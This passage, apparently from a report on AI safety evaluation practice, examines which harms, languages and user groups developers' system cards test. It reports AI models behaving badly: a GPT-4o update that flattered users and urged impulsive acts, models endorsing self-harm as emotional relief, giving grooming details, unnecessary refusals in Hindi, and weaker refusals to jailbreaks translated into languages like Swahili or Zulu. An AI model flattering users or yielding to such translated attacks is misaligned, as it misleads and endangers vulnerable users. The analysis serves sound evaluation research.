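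Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on bias and environmental impact. Environmental reporting kept falling in the third quarter of 2025, but the overall average partly recovered, rising from 0.28 to 0.66, close to its level in early 2024. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could have produced much of the rise. The averages also depend on which developers released models in each quarter. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release.

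The researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025 to find out why developers drop topics. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Several interviewees said sensitive content gets the most attention because an offensive answer can embarrass the company and because such content is easier to define and measure.

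Some of these reasons support the view that scope depends on cost and measurability. Developers lack reliable methods for measuring privacy risks, and one nonprofit interviewee said there were too few researchers to do the work. But difficulty cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting, because developers had already done it and stopped when their incentives changed. Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't show how common each reason is, but they do show that practical limits are not the only reason.

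The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They included developers' release reports whether or not those reports covered a topic, and a missing topic scored zero. They found most third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so nearly all of these had something to score. The gap is therefore better evidence that developers leave topics out than that they test carelessly. A company may also run tests it doesn't publish.

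Reuel and colleagues also had to choose a scope. They left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as growing inequality or loss of trust, and reports from outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, whose evaluations focus on other areas, such as biosecurity. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether companies neglect social impacts in favor of catastrophic risks, since a company that scored close to zero could still have done excellent work on bioweapons.

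### Persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and did not make it a Research Category. The company announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz criticized the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* because he had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, and other companies' frameworks lacked it.

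OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level." Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation or usage rules instead of a core risk. Persuasion also fits awkwardly with the five criteria. Whether it meets the fifth depends on the case. Propaganda usually works slowly, and people can argue back, so the harm may be neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy. But a country can't easily rerun an election after discovering that a campaign of fake accounts swung it.

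European rules have since led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, but OpenAI may not test for it. The governance framework includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. OpenAI has defined three levels of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because a single propaganda post can look like any other post, while a company that monitors its service can notice hundreds of accounts working together. But monitoring begins only after people can use the model.

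Anthropic follows the same rules and does test for manipulation before release. In its framework, a model reaches the first tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work of an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second tier if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the second tier's range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and measured persuasion on simulated people. This outcome gives some support to OpenAI's doubts about testing, but without the test, Anthropic wouldn't have known that it could not rule out the second tier.

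Anthropic also changed what it counts as an influence operation. Its earlier test of long conversations covered fake accounts, bot networks and campaigns disguised as grassroots movements. The replacement in the September card adds conversations where the requests look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and the user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually. The new grading rules also count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful. A change like this can lower a model's score even if the model behaves the same way.

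### Sycophancy and mental health

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

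*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the automated tests, trials by expert staff, safety tests, and experiment with a small number of users that OpenAI ran before releasing the update. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the experiment seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

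None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Employees had discussed sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but neither had become part of the release process. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had judged it to be bad without requiring a test for it.

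More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. An experiment that measures whether users like the answers is bad at detecting flattery, because flattery makes people like the answers more. OpenAI concluded that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a release. It also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus."

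In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced two related tests, one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the August 15 version of GPT-5, released before the tests existed, and on an updated version from October 3. The August version met OpenAI's policies in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. The October version met them in 97.6% and 92.6%.

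OpenAI does not publish an overall average, but if all categories count equally, adding the two tests lowers the August version's average from 81% on the eleven older categories to 75% on all thirteen. It also increases the October update's apparent improvement from about 5 points to about 13.

OpenAI drew these tests, too, from cases that its models had handled poorly, so the low scores don't mean that the August model failed most users in distress. But someone who saw only the older categories would have had little warning of the problem, since the model's lowest score on any of them was 65.3%, for threatening harassment.

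Both subjects have since become regular parts of OpenAI's cards. The newer tests use simulated users and long conversations, because some problems appear only after many messages. Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm suggest that testing long conversations matters a great deal. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of longer conversations. One fault was that it tended to agree that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, even while discouraging it. A test that checked only for self-harm instructions could have missed this.

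### Whether catastrophic harms should come first

The main argument for testing catastrophic harms first is their size, but companies are also less able to learn from them and correct them after a release. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days and changed its tests, but nobody could withdraw an engineered virus that way. OpenAI notes that past use of its models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before they first occur. A company with time for only one test before release therefore has reason to test for the harm it can't correct later.

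Another argument is that few others can do this work. Academics can test a public chatbot for stereotypes, and the third-party reports found by Reuel and colleagues show that many do. A serious test for help with bioweapons requires scarce experts and access to versions without safeguards, and it can take a lot of computing power. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's biological and cybersecurity safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip.

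But that argument also applies to some less dramatic subjects. Only developers know how much energy they used to train a model and how much they paid the people who labeled its data. If companies should concentrate on what outsiders can't assess, they should report these figures as well as test for bioweapons risks. Yet environmental impact and labor had the two lowest averages in the most recent quarter that Reuel and colleagues studied.

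The argument against neglecting common harms in favor of catastrophic ones is that so many people use these systems. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had received seriously damaging advice, that would have been 50,000 people a week. Thresholds for catastrophic risk can exclude harm of this kind. The threshold in OpenAI's governance framework is based on deaths from a single incident, so 51 deaths in one attack would exceed it, but 51 suicides after separate conversations would not. Someone who cares equally about every death has no reason to treat these cases differently, except that the attack might be harder to stop or turn out much larger.

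There is little direct evidence that tests for catastrophes displace other tests. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish many of both, and the developers whom Reuel and colleagues quote attribute the gaps to politics, reputation, business priorities and missing methods. The two kinds of test differ more clearly in what happens after a bad result. OpenAI admitted in its sycophancy review that its process for checking general behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for the safety risks it tracked. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a tracked risk until it has sufficient safeguards.

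A company still has more discretion over how to respond to bad results on common harms. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in simulated conversations than the model it was replacing, but experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

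## Which languages are tested

An evaluation's results apply only to the languages it tests, however many harms it covers. A model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples may refuse less reliably in Swahili or Telugu.

### What the system cards cover

Anthropic combines Fable 5.1's results on harmful requests in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese, into one harmless response rate. Anthropic used the same seven languages in its February 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also published a rate for each. Those rates were nearly equal, from 99.10% in Russian to 99.80% in Hindi. Rates of unnecessary refusal varied more between languages, especially for some older models. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.20% of harmless requests in English and 1.47% in Hindi, so Hindi speakers were refused unnecessarily about seven times as often, though still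 rarely.

The September card does not break results down by language, although a breakdown would be more useful there. Fable 5.1's overall rate without a system prompt was 94.67%, which leaves more room for differences between languages. If all seven languages had equal weight and six scored 96%, the seventh would have scored about 87%.

Anthropic covers many more languages when it tests knowledge. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on GMMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on a similar test in English and ten Indian languages. Anthropic's main test of harmful requests does not include Chichewa.

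OpenAI doesn't name any languages when it describes its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra. The real conversations behind them may well be in dozens of languages, but readers can't tell which. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* does give multilingual results for that model, which checks content against rules its users write. The results come from a knowledge exam that professionals translated into 14 languages. The exam shows whether the model understands each language, but not whether it applies safety rules equally well in all of them.

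Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a row for "Multilingual Safety", which describes an automated test "across multiple languages" without naming them. The same row in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives the score as a change of 0.1% from an earlier model, which doesn't show how safe either model was. By contrast, the company is specific about how many languages its models can handle, and its *Gemma 4 31B* page advertises support for more than 140.

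It is harder to find out which languages people use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) covers the 20 most common languages on claude.ai. At least 13 of these, including Portuguese, Indonesian and Dutch, are missing from the company's test of harmful requests.

The same study shows that Claude behaves somewhat differently across languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations, split evenly across the languages and three models, and had a Claude model label the values in each answer. After they controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore reach different conclusions about how good it is. Claude was most cautious in English, though caution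 varied less between languages than warmth did. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labels. The conversations were ordinary, so the study doesn't show how often Claude helps with harmful requests in each language.

### Why safety can differ by language

The most obvious explanation is training data. Anthropic suggests that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of text, and the same could be true of training it to refuse. But a model that is bad at a language can also be less dangerous in it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the independent researcher Gaikwad (2026) tested whether a model would reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. The model did so in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Gaikwad left these results out because they measured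 ability rather than safety.

Translation can also change a test. Canadian evaluators used Microsoft's translator to put test requests into Cantonese, but it often switched to Mandarin, and a native speaker had to make many corrections. The evaluators also judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and by those standards some requests meant to be malicious no longer were. In other tests, a translation may keep English names or lose the slang and euphemisms that a real user would choose.

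The grading model may also perform poorly in some languages. If it misses harmful advice in Japanese, the tested model will look safer in Japanese than it is.

Some harms are also missing from the English list that the translators start with. One question in a set written by African experts is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks of smoking. A translator working from a list of American health myths would have no reason to add it.

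Translated tests and tests written by native speakers measure different things. A translated test keeps the requests the same, so evaluators can compare a model's scores across languages and see whether its refusals carry over. Native speakers can write requests about the harms they come across, but then a lower score in Yoruba than in English might only mean that the Yoruba test was harder. An evaluator who can afford only one of these tests has to decide whether comparing languages matters more than covering local harms.

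### A joint test by nine governments and institutions

The largest of these translated tests was a joint project of government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both are now old. The full set had 699 requests in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated these from English into nine other languages, from French to Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 translated requests. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable.

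On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. Results were worst on jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half the prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, one by as much as 14 points.

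The institutes also had a third model grade the answers and compared its grades with those of the human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreements are as large as the gaps between languages that the test was supposed to measure. The rate for Swahili was 5% or less, so the disagreements did not simply follow how much training data a language has. In the most common disagreement, the grader passed an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Relying on automated grading alone would therefore have tended to overestimate safety, by different amounts in different languages.

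Vij and colleagues caution that they ran most of the tests only once and had few annotators for most languages. The Cantonese test covered only part of the material and left out jailbreaks, the hardest category. On that part, when a request got a bad answer in only one of the two languages, that language was as likely to be English as Cantonese.

### UbuntuGuard

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from local knowledge instead of an English list. In a project led by Google, 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda had written questions meant to expose problems in AI systems. The experts included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. The researchers took some of the English questions and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond to each. Other models then wrote two conversations per question, one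 in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into African languages.

UbuntuGuard tests whether a model can tell the two kinds of conversation apart, which is the job of the filters that companies place around their chatbots. The table shows F1 scores, which reach 100 if a model catches every violation without a false alarm.

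| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

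A filter's skill in English partly carries over to African languages. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard loses 12 points when the conversation is in an African language and another 7 when the rules are too. The larger version loses 43 points across both changes, so a bigger filter is not always safer. PolyGuard, a filter trained on many languages, does slightly better in African languages than in English, but it starts from a much lower score.

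The results also vary among the African languages. When everything was in the local language, the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili and 32% in Zulu, but 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Nyanja, also called Chichewa, is one of the languages in Anthropic's knowledge exam.

UbuntuGuard is only partly the work of native speakers, since the experts supplied the questions but machines wrote and translated the rest. For Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, one native speaker per language checked 20 examples, and nobody checked the other languages. The researchers discarded translations with poor automated scores. This left 98 of 388 test examples in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja, and eliminated Tumbuka, a language of Malawi. The translator did much worse on the rules than on the conversations, so bad translations that were not discarded may explain part of the decline in the last column.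 More tests of this kind are appearing, such as *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers refusals in African languages.

### Gaikwad's experiment and the coverage gap

UbuntuGuard measures how well models judge conversations. Gaikwad instead measured how often a chatbot itself gives harmful answers, in a small experiment on his own computer. He took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He then gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used another small model, a version of Llama Guard 3, to label the answers as safe or unsafe.

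None of the 75 English requests got an unsafe answer. There were 5 unsafe answers in Tagalog, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). In these five languages, requests that included background material, which HarmBench calls contextual requests, got unsafe answers 24 times out of 125, compared with 11 out of 250 for plain requests.

Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 experiments if the true rates were equal (*p* = 0.0013). The calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they are answers to five translations of the same 75 requests. If the same few requests caused problems in every language, the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value implies.

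Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and says it can't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from translation or grading errors. He tested one model, which was already two years old. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the 24% failure rate on contextual requests in that language. To check the translations, he kept only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 points. He did not run a similar check on the grader. This omission matters more, because a larger version of Llama Guard 3 did poorly on UbuntuGuard even in English, though it had to apply rules it was not built for.

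He considers his figures a lower bound because machine translation strips out local slang and references that could make an attack work. He may be right, but a grader that wrongly flags safe answers in Yoruba would push the figures up. The experiment is a good reason to test these languages properly, but it gives little idea of the true rates.

Gaikwad compares his results with the 79% jailbreak rate that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that developers have since closed much of the gap. Some narrowing is plausible, but the two numbers measure different things. Yong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any one of several less common languages, while Gaikwad's 9.3% is an average over single attempts.

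More broadly, Gaikwad describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the people a threat model is written for and the people who end up using the system. He disagrees with some people who conclude that human testers are becoming unnecessary because automated attackers now find more weaknesses on standard benchmarks. He argues that an automated attacker searches a fixed list of harms and can't find harms missing from the list. He compares this to medicine and cryptography. Academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics for about twenty years, until Ross Anderson showed in 1993 that almost all fraud at cash machines came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

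A company could also fill the gaps after release by adding each new harm to its tests once users report it. Gaikwad grants that this helps, but public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include harms to people outside that coverage.

He says his argument would be weakened if an automated attacker starting from an English-centered list found local harms as often as native evaluators do, or if failures were spread evenly across languages. He presents his experiment as a first test of the second possibility. The results support him on that point, but they don't show that the list of harms is incomplete, because every request came from an English benchmark. UbuntuGuard comes closer to testing whether the list is incomplete.

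### Which languages to choose

The strongest reason for testing only a few languages is that safety training carries over to others. Sonnet 4.6's nearly equal scores in seven languages support this, and even the older models in the joint exercise stayed fairly close to their English results. But Anthropic tests those seven languages for every model and presumably fixes the problems it finds, so those scores are weak evidence about languages it never tests. Sonnet 4.6's scores were also so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown a difference between languages. Anthropic had a harder version with less obvious requests, but ran it only in English.

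Cost is a good reason not to test hundreds of languages carefully. Each new language in the joint exercise needed up to 699 translated requests, plus native speakers to check the translations and judge the answers. A rough test is much cheaper. Gaikwad's took about two hours on a consumer computer, and he designed it so others could adapt it to a new language. A company could screen a hundred languages this way and hire native speakers where the results look bad. The screening would be least reliable for languages like Tumbuka, which translation programs handle worst, so the company would need to treat a failed translation as a reason to look closer.

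Evaluators will still have to test some languages first, and the order depends on the rule they use. The simplest rule is to start with the languages that have the most users. Another is to start where the expected harm is greatest, which depends on the number of users, how often the model fails them and how bad the failures are. Under a rule of equal regard, every user would get the same minimum protection, however many others speak their language, so testing would start where the risk to each user is highest.

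The three rules can each pick a different language. In this invented example, each user makes one risky request a year and all failures are equally bad.

| Language | Users | Failure rate | Failures a year | First choice under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 1% | 500,000 | Number of users |
| B | 10 million | 8% | 800,000 | Expected harm |
| C | 1 million | 20% | 200,000 | Equal regard |

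For Claude, the first rule would probably add Portuguese, Indonesian or Dutch to the present seven languages. The expected-harm rule might favor Bengali, which tied for the highest failure rate in Gaikwad's experiment and has over 200 million speakers. The equal-regard rule points to languages like Nyanja and Luganda, where the models made the most mistakes on UbuntuGuard. These picks are guesses, because nobody has published failure rates for current models in most of these languages. A company needs at least a rough test before it can apply either of the last two rules.

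People tend not to use a product that works badly in their language, so a company that tests only the languages most popular among its users may keep the others unpopular. Counting speakers instead would be harder, but it would favor a language like Cantonese, which has more than 85 million native speakers.

Vij and colleagues used a more practical rule for the joint exercise, choosing a mix of languages with more and less training data from those that had native speakers at the participating institutes. Swahili was probably easier to include because Kenya took part. This is a sensible way to run a test, but languages not represented at a government institute are likely to be left out again.

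Choosing test languages based on a model's users doesn't work well for deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose their language. Someone who speaks only English can use translation software to ask for help with a weapon in Zulu and translate the answer back. If the model's refusals are weak in Zulu, that endangers everyone, including people who don't speak it. For bioweapons and cyberattacks, a company therefore has reason to look for the language in which its safeguards are weakest, even if almost none of its customers speak it.

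## Which groups of people the tests represent

Two people who write to a chatbot in the same language can still need very different answers. A strict diet plan may be useful to a healthy adult and dangerous to a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. Evaluators make assumptions about people when they imagine who is using the model, decide who could be harmed, and choose the raters who judge the answers. A group can appear in one of these roles and be missing from the others. For example, the book club question in Anthropic's bias test checks whether the model stereotypes a 78-year-old, but it doesn't show how well the model advises users of that age.

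### Two meanings of "child safety"

Anthropic and OpenAI both test for child safety, but they give children different roles. In Anthropic's tests, the imagined user is mostly an adult who wants to exploit a child. Some ask about grooming tactics, and others ask for software that generates or distributes abuse material. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of longer conversations, compared with 100% on claude.ai. In some longer conversations, the model gave specifics about grooming to users who claimed an academic or protective purpose. Anthropic argues that this wouldn't help abusers much, because literature on protecting children already contains the same details.

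OpenAI tests the model's answers to teenagers in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. An answer that would be fine for an adult can fail, because OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers in several of these areas, such as a rule against romantic roleplay. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for under-18s on. These apply when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is a minor, so the scores provide little evidence of how the model would answer a 14-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult.

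Each company can defend the scope of its tests by pointing to the people it allows to use its chatbot. But Anthropic lets businesses build products for minors on its models if they add certain safeguards, and its child safety section has no separate score for how the model treats child users.

Other researchers have started to test for both kinds of harm. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of 500 test requests, covers adults who want to impersonate, profile or isolate minors, as well as children who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Failure rates across seven leading models ranged from 2% to 58%, and the pattern of failures varied between categories. A single average for "child safety" could hide the fact that a model refuses to help abusers but responds badly to children who depend on it emotionally.

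### KORA's simulated children

KORA, an open-source benchmark, is the most detailed public test that represents children as users. In *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*, Herlin writes that over 15 child safety experts, psychologists and researchers helped build it, and that KORA has no commercial interest in the results.

The children in KORA are simulated. The benchmark combines 25 risks with three age groups (7–9, 10–12 and 13–17) and ten motivations a child might have, for a total of 750 combinations. By default, GPT-4o writes eight short outlines for each combination, and another model expands them into full scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 then plays the child in a conversation where the tested model replies three times, and GPT-5.2 grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary.

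Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that 32 models from nine companies failed nearly half of the scenarios on average. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's six models, 55% for OpenAI's, and 13% for Mistral's. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. Anthropic bars children from its consumer app, yet its models treated simulated children best, so the scope of a company's published tests is a poor guide to how its models behave. All of these models are older than the ones in the September system cards.

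Herlin's team ran every test twice, once without telling the model the child's age and once with it. Every model scored higher with the age stated, by 26 points on average. The gain was 27 points on physical and legal safety but only 8 on bias and societal harm. OpenAI's tests for under-18s resemble the easier version, which states the age.

KORA's scores also depend on what its experts count as a harm. Two of the lowest were for academic dishonesty (16%) and "cognitive atrophy" (14%), in which a chatbot does so much of a child's thinking that the child stops making an effort. Many parents would agree that a chatbot shouldn't write their children's essays, but some would call this an educational problem and leave it out of a safety score. Without these two risks, the average would be higher.

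Another item in KORA's list is encouraging children to distrust parents or teachers or hide information from them. Suppose a gay teenager with hostile parents asks how to keep his relationship private. A model that helps him might fail this item, but urging him to tell his parents could put him at risk. The list also includes downplaying domestic abuse, which gives the judge some reason to pass the model that helps him, but the judge has to weigh one item against the other.

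Herlin reports that the best predictor of a high score was how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, which accounted for 77% of the variation between models. Some of that relationship is built into the test, because KORA's definition of mishandling a mental health problem includes, for example, conducting psychotherapy instead of redirecting the child to an adult or a professional.

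KORA has since tested 11 consumer apps in the same way. Its *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations failed, and that seven apps gave a child advice on becoming closer to a man in his twenties. The child in these conversations is both the user and the person at risk, and the adult who might do the harm never speaks to the model. A test in which only abusers ask for help would not cover this risk.

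According to the same post, KORA can't be sure its simulated children talk like real ones, and its short conversations miss attachments that build up over weeks. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney explains that Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, instead has its staff and child safety experts operate test accounts set to a specific age. This can take weeks per product, and he points out that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) uses 500 questions that people wrote in the language of 7-to-11-year-olds, based on situations that recur in news coverage and discussions of child safety.

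Children rarely rate the answers. *CAREBench* relied on parents and clinicians, and KORA on experts and a grading model. Evaluators have a good reason not to show children disturbing material, but teenagers could still say whether an answer sounded patronizing, or whether they would have stopped reading before it mentioned a helpline. Torney warns that grading rules can look thorough and still be "one team's judgment calls."

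### Older users

Tests for minors at least exist. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that evaluators otherwise assume a typical adult user and neglect older people in particular. They compare six stages of life on five factors:

- how well users understand what an AI system is,
- how easily they can stop using it,
- whether they are still learning, or trying to keep, the skills they hand over to it,
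- how much damage they can do by acting on a wrong answer, and
- how likely it is to replace their contact with other people.

Williams and Scurrell judge people over 65 to be at elevated risk on four of the five, more than any other age group. Many have trouble judging what a chatbot is but still control their own savings and medical decisions. Yet Williams and Scurrell find no protective rules or sets of tests designed for this age group.

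These ratings are an interpretation of research on aging, and nobody has yet measured how often chatbots fail older users. The incidents cited mostly involve insurers allegedly using algorithms to deny care and criminals cloning the voices of relatives. They are better evidence that older people suffer from other people's use of AI than that chatbots give them worse answers. Evaluators who want to measure those failures would also have to avoid treating every 70-year-old as confused, a stereotype that bias tests look for.

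### Groups in bias tests

The book club question comes from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or *BBQ* (2021), by Alicia Parrish and colleagues. *BBQ* covers stereotypes about nine characteristics, chosen for their relevance to English speakers in the United States: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socio-economic status. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those that contain enough information for an answer.

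The test therefore includes disabled people, but few of its questions are about them. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists the number of questions in each category, out of 58,492 in total. Race, alone or combined with gender or socio-economic status, accounts for 58% of them, disability for 2.7% and sexual orientation for 1.5%. If every question counts equally, a model whose accuracy on disability fell from 90% to 50% would lose only about one percentage point overall. Anthropic publishes no scores by category, so readers could not see such a drop.

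In *BanglaBBQ*, Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) checked whether the stereotype in each of *BBQ*'s 343 question templates exists in Bangladesh.

| Category | Questions in *BBQ* | Templates translated as they were | Templates changed | Templates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3,680 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Disability | 1,556 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Gender identity | 5,672 | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Physical appearance | 1,576 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
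| Religion | 1,200 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Socio-economic status | 6,864 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Nationality | 3,080 | 0 | 0 | All |
| Sexual orientation | 864 | 0 | 0 | All |
| Race, alone or combined | 34,000 | 0 | 0 | All |
| Total | 58,492 | 76 | 64 | 203 |

When the templates were adapted for Bangladesh, 59% were removed and only 22% were translated without other changes. Stereotypes about disability carried over best. Most of the religion templates didn't carry over, because they concerned groups that are rare in Bangladesh, such as Mormons, or reflected Western views of Muslims.

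Gomes and colleagues then wrote 466 new templates about marital status, regional origin, education, mental health, and the political attitudes of different age groups. These cover people such as widows, tea-garden workers, Rohingya refugees and graduates of religious schools. Bangladeshi students checked whether each stereotype was recognizable and common, and 372 templates passed. All four models tested, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaned toward the stereotype on ambiguous questions in both English and Bangla. They also showed more bias on the templates the students approved than on the ones they rejected, which suggests that the students identified real stereotypes. But these models are much older or smaller than Mythos 5.1, whose bias on such questions is unknown. *BBQ* also warns against using it as evidence about other cultures.

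Translating a test into the right language doesn't solve this problem. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version that adds caste and region, is available in Bengali (Bangla), but its stereotypes come from India.

Local tests have gaps too. Gomes and colleagues dropped sexual orientation because the original templates rely on American identities, and they left writing new templates to future work with the people concerned. Their reason is careful, but a model could do well on their test and still be prejudiced against gay Bangladeshis.

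### Disabled people as users and raters

In *BBQ*, disabled people are characters in stories, while *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) presents them mostly as users. For instance, a model asked how a blind person can cook an egg may suggest touching the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. Someone who is afraid to leave the house may ask for everything that could go wrong outside and get a complete list. General safety tests tend to miss such answers because the answers contain no slurs, threats or illegal instructions. The Microsoft researchers put 175 requests to three models, and even the requests with no hostile intent got a harmful answer about one time in seven.

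People with disabilities also helped decide what counts as harm. Over 100 of them joined workshops on how AI systems had failed them, and contributors could veto any category they didn't find meaningful. Four raters with experience of disability then judged the 525 answers, with two raters per answer.

The two raters disagreed on 143 answers (27.2%). Their agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity, which scored 0.09. A fifth rater, an expert in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, settled the disputes and judged 57 of the 143 answers harmful.

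That decision greatly affected the result. With the fifth rater's verdicts, 23.6% of all answers counted as harmful. The figure would have been 12.8% if every disputed answer had counted as safe, and 40% if a single objection had been enough to count an answer as harmful. Kim and colleagues found the same ranking of the three models with and without the disputed answers. The results are therefore more reliable for choosing between the models than for judging whether a model's failure rate is below 20%.

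The raters also tended to see the most harm in categories close to their own disability. A panel without blind members might have rated the egg advice as less serious.

### How judgments vary among 637 raters

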